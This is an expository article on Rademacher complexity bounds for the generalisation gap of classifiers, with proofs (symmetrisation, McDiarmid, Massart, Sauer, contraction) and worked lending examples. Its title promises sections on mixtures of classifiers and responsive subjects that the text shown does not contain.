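# Rademacher complexity bounds on the generalisation gap, for single classifiers, mixtures of classifiers and classifiers whose subjects respond

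## What the generalisation gap is and what Rademacher complexity measures

Rademacher complexity, a concept from statistical learning theory, measures how rich a class of functions is by how well its functions can match random noise. It is mainly used to bound how much worse a classifier will do on new data than on its training data. A classifier is any rule that assigns a label to a case from its features. For example, a lender's rule might predict from an applicant's income and debts whether the applicant will repay. Learning algorithms pick rules that do well on past cases, and these rules usually do somewhat worse on new ones. Rademacher complexity is named after the mathematician Hans Rademacher, as are random variables that take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability.

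### Risk, empirical risk and the gap between them

Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi stress in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory* that prediction is impossible without an assumption linking training data to test data. The usual assumption is independent sampling, which means that the training examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each a pair $z_i=(x_i,y_i)$ of features and label, and all future examples come independently from one unknown distribution.

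A loss scores each prediction with a number between 0 and 1. For plain classification it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Every classifier then has a loss function $f$, which takes an example $(x,y)$ to the loss that the classifier incurs on it, and the loss class $F$ is the set of these functions, one for each classifier under consideration. Two averages matter:

$$L(f)=\mathbb{E}\,f(z),\qquad \hat L_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(z_i).$$

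The generalisation gap of a classifier $f$ is $L(f)-\hat L_n(f)$, where $L(f)$ is the risk, the expected loss on a new example, and $\hat L_n(f)$ is the empirical risk, the average loss on the $n$ training examples. Only the empirical risk is observable, but adding an upper bound on the gap to it gives an upper bound on the risk. For example, if a classifier errs on 4% of the training examples and its gap is at most 3 percentage points, its risk is at most 7%.

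### Why a guarantee for one classifier is not enough

Take a single classifier, settled before anyone has looked at the sample. Its losses on the $n$ examples are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean $L(f)$, and their average should lie close to that mean. Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 makes "close" precise. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it for sums of bounded independent variables; for average losses it becomes

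$$P\big(L(f)-\hat L_n(f)\ge t\big)\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Call the right-hand side $\delta$ and solve for $t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(f)\le \hat L_n(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a thousand examples and $\delta=0.05$ the added term is 0.039, whatever the classifier and whatever the distribution.

A learning algorithm breaks the condition because it chooses its function after seeing the sample. Rudin explains the problem in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*. For each fixed function, most samples are "good", meaning that they give an empirical risk near the true risk. But the exceptional samples differ from function to function, so on the sample the algorithm sees, some functions may have an empirical risk far from their true risk. An algorithm that looks for low empirical risk can easily choose one of them.

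Suppose repayment is a fair coin flip, so that every rule has risk 1/2. A lender generates a thousand rules at random, each with an independent coin-flip answer for every applicant, and tests them all on ten past cases. The chance that any one rule gets all ten right is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%, which is below the 0.7% upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that at least one of the thousand gets all ten right is about 62%. If the lender keeps such a rule, its empirical risk is 0 but its risk is still 1/2.

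Bousquet and colleagues give an extreme example of this, in which the class contains every function from features to labels, the features determine the label, and no single feature value has positive probability. For any sample, the class then contains a function that is right on every sample point and wrong everywhere else. Its gap is 1, the largest possible, however large the sample.

One remedy is to hold back some fresh examples for testing. Relative to those the trained classifier does count as fixed, and Hoeffding's inequality applies again. The drawback, which Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, point out, is that the test examples are lost to training. The other remedy is a uniform bound, one that holds for all members of the class at once. It limits

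$$\sup_{f\in F}\big(L(f)-\hat L_n(f)\big),$$

where the supremum, sup, is the least upper bound, which is the maximum whenever there is one. Whichever function the algorithm ends up with, its gap cannot exceed the largest gap in the class.

For a class of $N$ functions a uniform bound is easy to get. The probability that at least one of $N$ bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, here $Ne^{-2nt^2}$, and solving for $t$ as before gives a gap of at most

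$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every function in the class. With a thousand rules and a thousand examples the margin grows from 0.039 to 0.070, which is not a bad price. Still, the number of functions is a crude way to measure a class. Most classes of interest are infinite, the set of all income cut-offs among them. And the count makes no difference between two rules that disagree about one applicant in a million and two that disagree about half of all applicants.

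### The definition, and noise

Rademacher complexity puts a test against noise in place of the count. Keep the sample $S=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ as it is and toss a fair coin for each example, writing $\sigma_i=+1$ for heads and $\sigma_i=-1$ for tails. The average $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i f(z_i)$ is high when $f$ happens to be large on the heads and small on the tails. The coins have nothing to do with the data, so any such match is an accident. For each set of tosses, take the function in the class that matches best, and then average over all tosses:

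$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\,\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(z_i).$$

This is the empirical Rademacher complexity of $F$ on the sample $S$. Its expected value over samples of size $n$ is the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n(F)$. In the standard bound, the generalisation gap of every member of $F$ is at most $2\mathfrak R_n(F)$ plus a small sampling term.

For classifiers with two labels the link to noise is an exact identity, which Bousquet and colleagues derive. Code the labels as +1 and −1 and let $G$ be the class of classifiers. The loss of $g\in G$ on an example is $\frac12(1-y\,g(x))$. In the sum over signs the constant 1/2 contributes nothing on average. What remains contains the products $-\sigma_i y_i$, and these are again fair coins, so they can simply take over the name $\sigma_i$. Hence

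$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\sup_{g\in G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i)=\frac12-\mathbb{E}_\sigma\min_{g\in G}\frac{\#\{i:\,g(x_i)\ne\sigma_i\}}{n}.$$

Suppose we replace the true labels with coin flips and find the classifier in $G$ that makes the fewest errors on them. The complexity on the right-hand side is 1/2 minus the average of that classifier's error rate. Every classifier has a risk of exactly 1/2 on coin-flip labels, so the complexity is the average generalisation gap that the class would produce if there were nothing to learn. In *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, Koltchinskii concludes that a reasonable class should separate positive from negative examples when the labels are correct and fail to do so when they are random.

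For losses of 0 and 1, the complexity ranges from 0 to 1/2. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the function is fixed before the coins are tossed and the signs average out. No class has a lower complexity, since its best match to the signs is at least as good as that of any one function picked beforehand. A class that can fit every labelling of the sample has complexity 1/2. Its losses can take every pattern of 0s and 1s, so some function in it has loss 1 on every point whose coin came up heads and loss 0 on the rest, and on average half the coins come up heads. If the class can do this for samples of every size, the complexity stays at 1/2 however much data there is.

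### Thresholds on three points

Between the extremes, consider a lender who predicts repayment (label 1) for every applicant whose credit score is at or above some cut-off, and default (label 0) for the rest. The class contains one rule for each possible cut-off. Three applicants with different scores, in rising order, can receive only four labellings: 000, 001, 011 and 111. Let the true labels all be 0 for the moment, so that the loss patterns are the same four strings. (Other true labels give the same complexity. Changing one reverses the sign of the coin for that example and adds a term that averages to zero.)

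The supremum is the largest of the sums $0$, $\sigma_3$, $\sigma_3+\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3+\sigma_2+\sigma_1$. These are the successive positions of a random walk that starts at 0 and takes three steps of +1 or −1, given by the coins in order from the highest score to the lowest, so the supremum is the highest point of the walk.

| Coins $\sigma_1\sigma_2\sigma_3$ | Positions of the walk | Highest point |
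|---|---|---|
| + + + | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| − + + | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 2 |
| + − + | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| − − + | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 |
| + + − | 0, −1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| − + − | 0, −1, 0, −1 | 0 |
| + − − | 0, −1, −2, −1 | 0 |
| − − − | 0, −1, −2, −3 | 0 |

The highest points add up to 8 over eight equally likely patterns, so their mean is 1. Dividing by $n=3$ gives an empirical Rademacher complexity of 1/3. The experiment with random labels gives the same number. Of the eight ways to label three applicants, cut-offs fit four perfectly, and in each of the other four the best cut-off mislabels one applicant. The average error rate is therefore 1/6, and 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3.

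The empirical complexity depends on the sample. If all three applicants had the same score, only the labellings 000 and 111 would be possible, and the complexity would drop to 1/4. When scores vary continuously, such ties have probability zero, so the empirical and expected complexities are equal.

With $n$ applicants the walk has $n$ steps. The mean highest point of a long walk is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, so the complexity is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. This approximation is poor at $n=3$, where it gives 0.46 and the exact value is 0.33. At a hundred applicants it gives 0.080 against an exact 0.075, and at ten thousand both are close to 0.008. So a class with infinitely many members can have a complexity that shrinks towards zero as the number of applicants grows. The complexity depends on how many of the $2^n$ labellings the cut-offs can produce and how similar those labellings are to one another.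 The VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, is 1 for this class, because no cut-off gives the lower of two scores a 1 and the higher a 0.

### Where the idea came from, and why constants differ

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded the theory of uniform bounds in 1971, with bounds that depend on the number of labellings a class can produce. Later researchers introduced random signs to simplify the proofs. Koltchinskii traces the use of random signs in this field to his own work of 1981, to Pollard in 1982 and especially to Giné and Zinn in 1984. For some years they were used only in proofs. In a paper published in 2001, Koltchinskii proposed computing the signed maximum from the data and using it as a penalty on rich classes. He argued that penalties based on the VC dimension are too cautious for most distributions because they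 must cover every distribution. Bartlett and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2002, with an average over many draws of the signs. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson credit both papers, and separate work by Mendelson, with first treating the quantity as a measure of complexity in its own right.

The definition of Rademacher complexity varies between papers. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, a standard reference, use a factor of $2/n$ where the definition above has $1/n$, and take the absolute value of the sum before the supremum. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, wrote out the theory in the proof assistant Lean, so that a computer checks each step. They use $1/n$ with the absolute value, keep a second version without the absolute value, and prove lemmas relating the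 two.

| Text | Factor | Absolute value | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and colleagues | $1/n$ | no | averaged |
| Bartlett and colleagues | $2/n$ | no | averaged |
| Koltchinskii | $1/n$ | yes | one draw |
| Bartlett and Mendelson | $2/n$ | yes | averaged |
| Sonoda and colleagues | $1/n$ | yes | averaged |

Constants from here on go with the first row. The factor is simple to convert: halve any complexity that uses $2/n$. The absolute value takes more care. Write $\mathfrak R^{\mathrm{abs}}_n$ for the version with $1/n$ and an absolute value. If the class contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$, the absolute value changes nothing. Loss classes are not like that, since losses are never negative. For functions with values between −1 and 1 the general relation is

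$$\mathfrak R_n(F)\;\le\;\mathfrak R^{\mathrm{abs}}_n(F)\;\le\;2\,\mathfrak R_n(F)+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a number never exceeds its absolute value. The right-hand one follows from comparing every function's signed average with that of any fixed function $f_0$ in the class. The largest excess above the signed average of $f_0$ and the largest shortfall below it each have mean $\mathfrak R_n(F)$, and the signed average of $f_0$ itself has mean absolute value at most $1/\sqrt n$. Bartlett and Mendelson's complexity is $2\,\mathfrak R^{\mathrm{abs}}_n(F)$, so it lies between $2\,\mathfrak R_n(F)$ and $4\,\mathfrak R_n(F)+2/\sqrt n$.

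The choice of definition affects the complexity. In the threshold example, with true labels all 0, the absolute value replaces the highest point of the walk with the walk's greatest distance from 0, which has mean 7/4. The same class on the same three points then has complexity 7/12 with the factor $1/n$, and 7/6 in the convention of Bartlett and Mendelson, compared with 1/3 without the absolute value. A single function always has complexity 0 without the absolute value, but with it, a classifier that is wrong on all three applicants has complexity 1/2 with the factor $1/n$.

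The identity for two-label classifiers introduces a further factor of 2, because a class $G$ with values ±1 has twice the complexity of its loss class $F$. If $G$ fits every labelling, its complexity is 1 and that of $F$ is 1/2. (Bousquet and colleagues give the value 1/2 for $G$ at one point, but under their own definition it is the value for $F$.) Published bounds can therefore look different but agree. Bartlett and Mendelson add half of the complexity of $G$, as they define it, to the empirical risk, while Bousquet and colleagues add twice the complexity of $F$. These penalties are equal if $G$ contains the opposite of each of its classifiers.

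## The proof of the standard bound, and how its complexity term is computed

Let $F$ be a set of functions from examples to losses in $[0,1]$, fixed before anyone sees the data, and let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be independent draws from one distribution. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f\in F$ satisfies

$$L(f)\;\le\;\hat L_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_n(F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

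Bartlett and Mendelson proved this bound for two-label classifiers, and the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives the general form above. The last term is the same as the one Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single classifier, so the bound adds only $2\mathfrak R_n(F)$ to account for an algorithm choosing its classifier after seeing the data. For losses between $a$ and $b$, the last term is multiplied by $b-a$.

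Let $\Phi(S)=\sup_{f\in F}\big(L(f)-\hat L_n(f)\big)$ be the largest gap in the class on the sample $S$. The proof shows that $\Phi(S)$ rarely exceeds its mean by much, and then that this mean is at most $2\mathfrak R_n(F)$. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, proves what it calls the "Fundamental Generalization Bound" in the same way.

### The largest gap stays near its mean

Hoeffding's inequality covers averages, and $\Phi$ is not an average. Colin McDiarmid's inequality of 1989 covers any function of independent variables that no single variable can change by much. Suppose that $g(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ changes by at most $c_i$ when $z_i$ alone changes. Then

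$$P\big(g-\mathbb{E}g\ge t\big)\le \exp\!\Big(\frac{-2t^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\Big).$$

Sutherland (2024), in *Rademacher Complexity*, proves it by letting the variables become known one at a time. The expected value of $g$, given what is known so far, starts at $\mathbb{E}g$ and ends at $g$ itself. Learning $z_i$ moves it by some amount $D_i$, which has mean zero and lies in an interval of length at most $c_i$, whatever the earlier values were. For such a variable, Hoeffding's lemma gives $\mathbb{E}e^{\lambda D_i}\le e^{\lambda^2c_i^2/8}$ for every $\lambda$. Multiplying the $n$ factors together gives

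$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(g-\mathbb{E}g)}\le e^{\lambda^2\sum_i c_i^2/8}.$$

By Markov's inequality the probability that $g-\mathbb{E}g$ reaches $t$ is then at most $e^{-\lambda t+\lambda^2\sum c_i^2/8}$, and $\lambda=4t/\sum c_i^2$ makes this smallest.

Now replace one training example. Each empirical risk moves by at most $1/n$, so every gap moves by at most $1/n$, and so does the largest. With $c_i=1/n$ the sum of squares is $1/n$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$

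$$\Phi(S)\le\mathbb{E}\,\Phi(S)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The size of the class does not affect this step, so the largest of infinitely many gaps obeys the same deviation bound as the gap of a single function.

### A second sample and random signs

The mean $\mathbb{E}\,\Phi(S)$ is awkward because it contains the risks $L(f)$, which depend on the unknown distribution. The remedy is to imagine a second sample $S'=(z_1',\dots,z_n')$, independent of the training sample and drawn in the same way. Nobody collects it. As Binghamton University's *Rademacher complexity* puts it, this "ghost sample" exists only in the proof. The risk of $f$ is the expected value of its average loss on $S'$, so

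$$\mathbb{E}\,\Phi(S)=\mathbb{E}_S\sup_{f\in F}\mathbb{E}_{S'}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(z_i')-f(z_i)\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{S,S'}\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(z_i')-f(z_i)\big).$$

The inequality holds because choosing $f$ after seeing $S'$ gives a maximum that is, on average, at least as large as the one from choosing a single $f$ based on the average over $S'$. The right-hand side measures how much better any function in the class can perform on a training set than on a test set of the same size.

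Since $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are independent with the same distribution, swapping them changes nothing about the distribution of the two samples taken together. A swap does reverse the sign of $f(z_i')-f(z_i)$, for every $f$ at once. The expected supremum is therefore the same for any pattern of swaps, and it stays the same if coin flips decide the pattern:

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(z_i')-f(z_i)\big)=\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\big(f(z_i')-f(z_i)\big).$$

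This is symmetrisation, the step that brings the random signs into a problem that had none. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the right-hand side is at most

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_if(z_i')+\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(-\sigma_i)f(z_i)=2\,\mathfrak R_n(F).$$

Both terms equal $\mathfrak R_n(F)$, because $-\sigma_i$ is as fair a coin as $\sigma_i$. That completes the proof.

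The factor 2 comes only from the split, which allows one function to do best on the second sample and a different one on the first. The factor is larger than necessary for many classes, but no smaller constant works for all of them, because in the extreme class of Bousquet and colleagues, which contains every function from features to labels, the largest gap is 1 and the complexity is 1/2.

### What the proof assumes

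The proof uses the independence of the examples in both McDiarmid's inequality and the swap. If a lender's file of 10,000 records contains every applicant twice, only 5,000 records are independent, and using $n=10{,}000$ makes the sampling term too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The proof uses the limit on the loss in McDiarmid's inequality, because a single example with an enormous loss could otherwise change $\Phi$ by any amount.

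The proof requires the class $F$ to be fixed before the data are drawn. A swap alters the training sample, so if $F$ depended on the sample, it would change too, and the two expected suprema would no longer be equal. Suppose the lender with a thousand coin-flip rules finds one that got all ten past cases right, and declares that rule to be the whole class. The complexity of this class is 0, so for $\delta=0.05$ the formula would allow a gap of at most 0.39, but the real gap is 0.5. The lender finds such a rule 62% of the time, so the bound would fail far more often than the 5% the theorem permits. The complexity term has to be computed for all thousand rules.

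The proof also needs a technical condition, because the supremum over an uncountable class may not be a random variable, in which case probabilities are not defined for it. Sonoda and colleagues had to address this in their computer-checked proof. They prove the bound for countable classes, then extend it to classes with continuous parameters, provided that the loss on each example varies continuously with the parameter. Under that condition, a countable dense set of parameter values has the same supremum as the full set. The condition fails for credit-score cut-offs, because the loss jumps as the cut-off changes, but the rational cut-offs still give the same supremum as all cut-offs.

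The proof assumes nothing else about $F$. It holds for any fixed set of functions from examples to $[0,1]$, whether they are built from linear rules, trees or networks.

### Measuring the complexity on the sample

The empirical complexity $\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)$ can take the place of $\mathfrak R_n(F)$, which depends on the unknown distribution. Replacing one example changes $\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)$ by at most $1/n$, so McDiarmid's inequality applies to it as well. Allowing a failure probability of $\delta/2$ for each of the two uses of the inequality gives, for all $f\in F$,

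$$L(f)\le\hat L_n(f)+2\,\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The factor of 3 in the last term is the sum of 1 for the largest gap and 2 for the doubled complexity. Applying McDiarmid's inequality just once, to $\Phi(S)-2\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)$, tightens the bound slightly. This difference has a mean of at most zero and changes by at most $3/n$ when one example is replaced, so the factor of 3 remains but $\ln(1/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$. At $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is then 0.037, compared with 0.012 when $\mathfrak R_n(F)$ itself is known.

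In principle, a computer could find the complexity, since Bartlett and Mendelson show that one sample and a single draw of the signs are enough to estimate it to within an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. But the maximisation is hard to compute. For losses of 0 and 1, it means finding the classifier with the fewest errors on coin-flip labels, and Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, note that minimising training errors is NP-hard even for linear classifiers. In practice, people therefore mostly derive bounds on the complexity mathematically.

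### Empirical risk minimisation

Suppose the algorithm picks $\hat f$, a function with the lowest empirical risk in $F$, and let $f^*$ be the function in $F$ with the lowest risk. Then

$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\big[L(\hat f)-\hat L_n(\hat f)\big]+\big[\hat L_n(\hat f)-\hat L_n(f^*)\big]+\big[\hat L_n(f^*)-L(f^*)\big].$$

The theorem bounds the opening bracket. The middle one is never positive, by the choice of $\hat f$. In the final bracket $f^*$ does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality is enough. With a failure probability of $\delta/2$ for each inequality,

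$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)\le2\,\mathfrak R_n(F)+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. In expectation the excess is at most $2\mathfrak R_n(F)$, since the final bracket averages to zero. For credit-score cut-offs, whose complexity at ten thousand applicants is about 0.008, the high-probability bound comes to 0.043. The cut-off that did best on past applicants is then at most 4.3 percentage points worse than the best possible cut-off.

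A larger class may contain a better $f^*$ but has a higher complexity. One can let the data decide between several classes $F_1,F_2,\dots$ by adding a penalty $p_r$ to the lowest empirical risk in each $F_r$ and taking the class with the smallest total. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin show what this achieves. If no function in $F_r$ has a risk and an empirical risk that differ by more than $p_r$, for every $r$ at once, the selected function has a risk of at most

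$$\min_r\Big(\inf_{f\in F_r}L(f)+2p_r\Big).$$

The algorithm does about as well as it would if the right class were known in advance. The penalties are valid for all $k$ classes at once if each uses $\delta/k$ in place of $\delta$.

### The reverse inequality

A small complexity guarantees small gaps. The converse holds too, for deviations in either direction:

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F}\big|L(f)-\hat L_n(f)\big|\;\ge\;\frac12\,\mathfrak R_n(F)-\frac{1}{4\sqrt n}.$$

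The proof, which follows Rakhlin (2020), in *Mathematical Statistics*, runs symmetrisation backwards. Subtract 1/2 from every loss, which alters neither the complexity nor the deviations, and write each function as $f=(f-L(f))+L(f)$. For the part $f-L(f)$, bring in a ghost sample in place of $L(f)$ and undo the swaps:

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\big(f(z_i)-L(f)\big)\le\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(z_i)-f(z_i')\big)\le2\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{f\in F}\big|L(f)-\hat L_n(f)\big|.$$

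The part $L(f)$ is the average of the signs times a constant between −1/2 and 1/2. The average has mean absolute value at most $1/\sqrt n$, so this part contributes at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$. Adding the two parts and dividing by 2 gives the result. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin give a similar inequality for the version of the complexity with an absolute value, and conclude that for bounded losses the complexity tends to zero exactly when the largest deviation does. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls the backward argument "desymmetrization".

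The absolute value in the reverse inequality is essential. For example, let scores vary continuously, and let $F$ contain the losses of all classifiers that are wrong at only finitely many scores. Each of these classifiers has risk 0, so the gap $L(f)-\hat L_n(f)$ is never positive. Yet the class can fit every labelling of any sample, so its complexity is 1/2 and the theorem allows a gap of 1. A high complexity therefore shows that empirical risks are unreliable, but they may only overestimate the true risk, which is harmless.

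### Finite classes: Massart's lemma

The tools for bounding the complexity apply to a fixed sample. As *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) points out, that is why textbooks state them for the empirical complexity. If a bound is the same for every sample, it also holds for $\mathfrak R_n(F)$.

On a fixed sample a function matters only through its vector of losses $a=(f(z_1),\dots,f(z_n))$. Let $A$ be a set of $N$ such vectors, none longer than $r$ in the Euclidean norm. Massart's lemma, named after the statistician Pascal Massart, is the inequality

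$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma\max_{a\in A}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ia_i\le\frac{r\sqrt{2\ln N}}{n}.$$

For the proof, let $M$ be the maximum over $A$ of the sums $\sum_i\sigma_ia_i$ and take any $\lambda>0$. Jensen's inequality, and the fact that a maximum of positive numbers is at most their sum, give

$$e^{\lambda\mathbb{E}M}\le\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda M}\le\sum_{a\in A}\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{e^{\lambda a_i}+e^{-\lambda a_i}}2\le N\,e^{\lambda^2r^2/2},$$

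where the last step uses $(e^x+e^{-x})/2\le e^{x^2/2}$. Taking logarithms leaves $\mathbb{E}M\le\ln N/\lambda+\lambda r^2/2$, and $\lambda=\sqrt{2\ln N}/r$ makes this $r\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

For losses between 0 and 1 the vectors can be as long as $\sqrt n$, which gives a complexity of at most $\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$. It pays to centre the losses first. Subtracting 1/2 from every entry leaves the complexity unchanged and halves the greatest possible length, so that

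$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2n}}.$$

### VC dimension and Sauer's lemma

An infinite class of classifiers with losses of 0 and 1 still produces at most $2^n$ different loss vectors on $n$ examples, and often far fewer. Sauer's lemma, which several mathematicians found independently, limits their number. If the VC dimension is $d$ and $n\ge d$, the number of vectors is at most

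$$\sum_{k=0}^d\binom nk\le\Big(\frac{en}d\Big)^d.$$

A counting argument proves this. A set $A$ of 0–1 strings shatters a set of positions if the strings show every possible pattern there, and any nonempty $A$ shatters the empty set. Then $A$ shatters at least as many sets of positions as it has strings. The proof is by induction on the length of the strings. Sorting the strings by their last digit and deleting that digit leaves two sets $A_0$ and $A_1$ of shorter strings, each of which, by induction, shatters at least as many sets as it has strings. $A$ shatters every set that either of them shatters. If both shatter the same set, $A$ also shatters that set with the last position added, which makes up for counting the set twice. A class of VC dimension $d$ shatters no set of more than $d$ points, so it produces at most as many strings as there are sets of at most $d$ points, which is the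 sum above.

Putting this number into Massart's lemma gives

$$\mathfrak R_n(F)\le\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(en/d)}{2n}}.$$

The union bound can count loss vectors instead of classifiers only after symmetrisation. The set of possible vectors depends on the sample, and Hoeffding's inequality needs functions that are fixed independently of the sample it is applied to. After symmetrisation, we can hold the sample fixed and let only the signs vary, so the union bound has to cover only a finite list of vectors.

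Rakhlin removes the logarithm from the bound by chaining, which approximates the class by a series of increasingly fine finite sets instead of treating all the vectors as unrelated. The complexity is then at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, and for some distributions it is of that order. One example is data that fall equally often on $d$ points that the class shatters. Each point receives about $n/d$ of the coins, and some classifier in the class is wrong at exactly the points where heads outnumber tails. For $n$ much larger than $d$, the complexity is about $0.4\sqrt{d/n}$.

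The number of parameters is a poor guide to the VC dimension. The rules that label a whole number $x$ by the sign of $\sin(wx)$ have one parameter, $w$, but their VC dimension is infinite, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin note. They use this example to show that turning real-valued scores into labels can make a class look richer than the scores are.

### Linear functions with bounded weights

Many classifiers compute a score $\langle w,x\rangle$, a weighted sum of the features, and predict its sign. Let $H_B$ be the class of these scores with weight vectors of length at most $B$. For a given set of coins the best $w$ points in the direction of $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$ and has length $B$, so

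$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_S(H_B)=\frac Bn\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\|\le\frac Bn\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_ix_i\Big\|^2}=\frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2}.$$

In the last step, the products $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ with $i\ne j$ average to zero. If no feature vector is longer than $C$, the complexity is at most $BC/\sqrt n$.

The number of features does not appear in this bound. Bartlett and Mendelson use the same calculation for kernel methods, which in effect compute linear scores from a very large or infinite number of derived features, with the kernel value $k(x_i,x_i)$ in place of $\|x_i\|^2$. Sutherland points out that bounding the expected complexity requires no strict limit on the length of the feature vectors, since it is at most $B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2/n}$. This allows normally distributed data, for instance.

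If the weights' absolute values must instead sum to at most $B$, the best $w$ puts all its weight on one feature, with a plus or a minus sign. With $p$ features, each between −1 and 1, there are only $2p$ such choices, and Massart's lemma gives the bound $B\sqrt{2\ln(2p)/n}$. This bound does depend on the number of features, but only through its logarithm.

### The contraction rule

The theorem uses the complexity of the loss class, but the linear bound is on the complexity of the score class. The contraction rule connects the two when the loss does not change abruptly with the score. If the loss on example $i$ is $\phi_i$ applied to the score, and each $\phi_i$ is Lipschitz with constant $K$, meaning that $|\phi_i(s)-\phi_i(t)|\le K|s-t|$ for all $s$ and $t$, then the complexity of the loss class is at most $K$ times that of the score class.

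The proof replaces the functions $\phi_i$ one at a time. Let $a$ run over the vectors of scores that the class can produce on the sample. Fix all coins except $\sigma_1$ and write $s(a)=\sum_{i\ge2}\sigma_i\phi_i(a_i)$. The average over the two values of $\sigma_1$ is

$$\frac12\sup_{a,a'}\big[\phi_1(a_1)-\phi_1(a_1')+s(a)+s(a')\big]\le\frac12\sup_{a,a'}\big[K|a_1-a_1'|+s(a)+s(a')\big].$$

Swapping $a$ and $a'$ does not change $s(a)+s(a')$, so we can assume $a_1\ge a_1'$ and drop the absolute value. This leaves the average over $\sigma_1$ of $\sup_a[\sigma_1Ka_1+s(a)]$, in which multiplication by $K$ has replaced $\phi_1$. Repeating the argument for the other examples replaces every $\phi_i$ with multiplication by $K$.

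The logistic loss has Lipschitz constant 1, so Sutherland concludes that the expected excess risk of logistic regression with bounded weights is at most $2BC/\sqrt n$. An earlier lecture in the same course used a finite grid to cover the set of weight vectors, which leads to a bound that grows with the number of features.

### The margin bound

The contraction rule does not apply to the 0–1 loss, which jumps when the score crosses zero. The way round this is to put a gentler function above it. With labels $y=\pm1$, the margin of a score function $f$ on an example is $y\,f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right and large when it is right by a wide distance. Take a function $\phi$ with values in $[0,1]$ that is at least 1 wherever the margin is zero or negative and has Lipschitz constant $K$. The error rate is at most the expected value of $\phi(y\,f(x))$. Applying the theorem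 to these losses and then the contraction rule gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $f$ in the score class $G$,

$$P\big(y\,f(x)\le0\big)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi\big(y_if(x_i)\big)+2K\,\mathfrak R_n(G)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the margin bound of Bartlett and Mendelson, with smaller constants because the definition of complexity used here omits the absolute value. The function $\phi$ is usually a ramp that falls from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin $\gamma$, so $K=1/\gamma$. The average of $\phi$ is then at most the share of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$.

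For linear scores with $B=C=1$, a sample of 10,000 and $\gamma=0.2$, the complexity term is $2/(0.2\times100)=0.10$. If 3% of the training examples have a margin below 0.2, the error rate on new data is at most $0.03+0.10+0.012$, or about 14%. The bound is the same whether there are ten features or ten million. With ten million features, a linear classifier can give 10,000 examples any labels, so a bound based on VC dimension would be vacuous.

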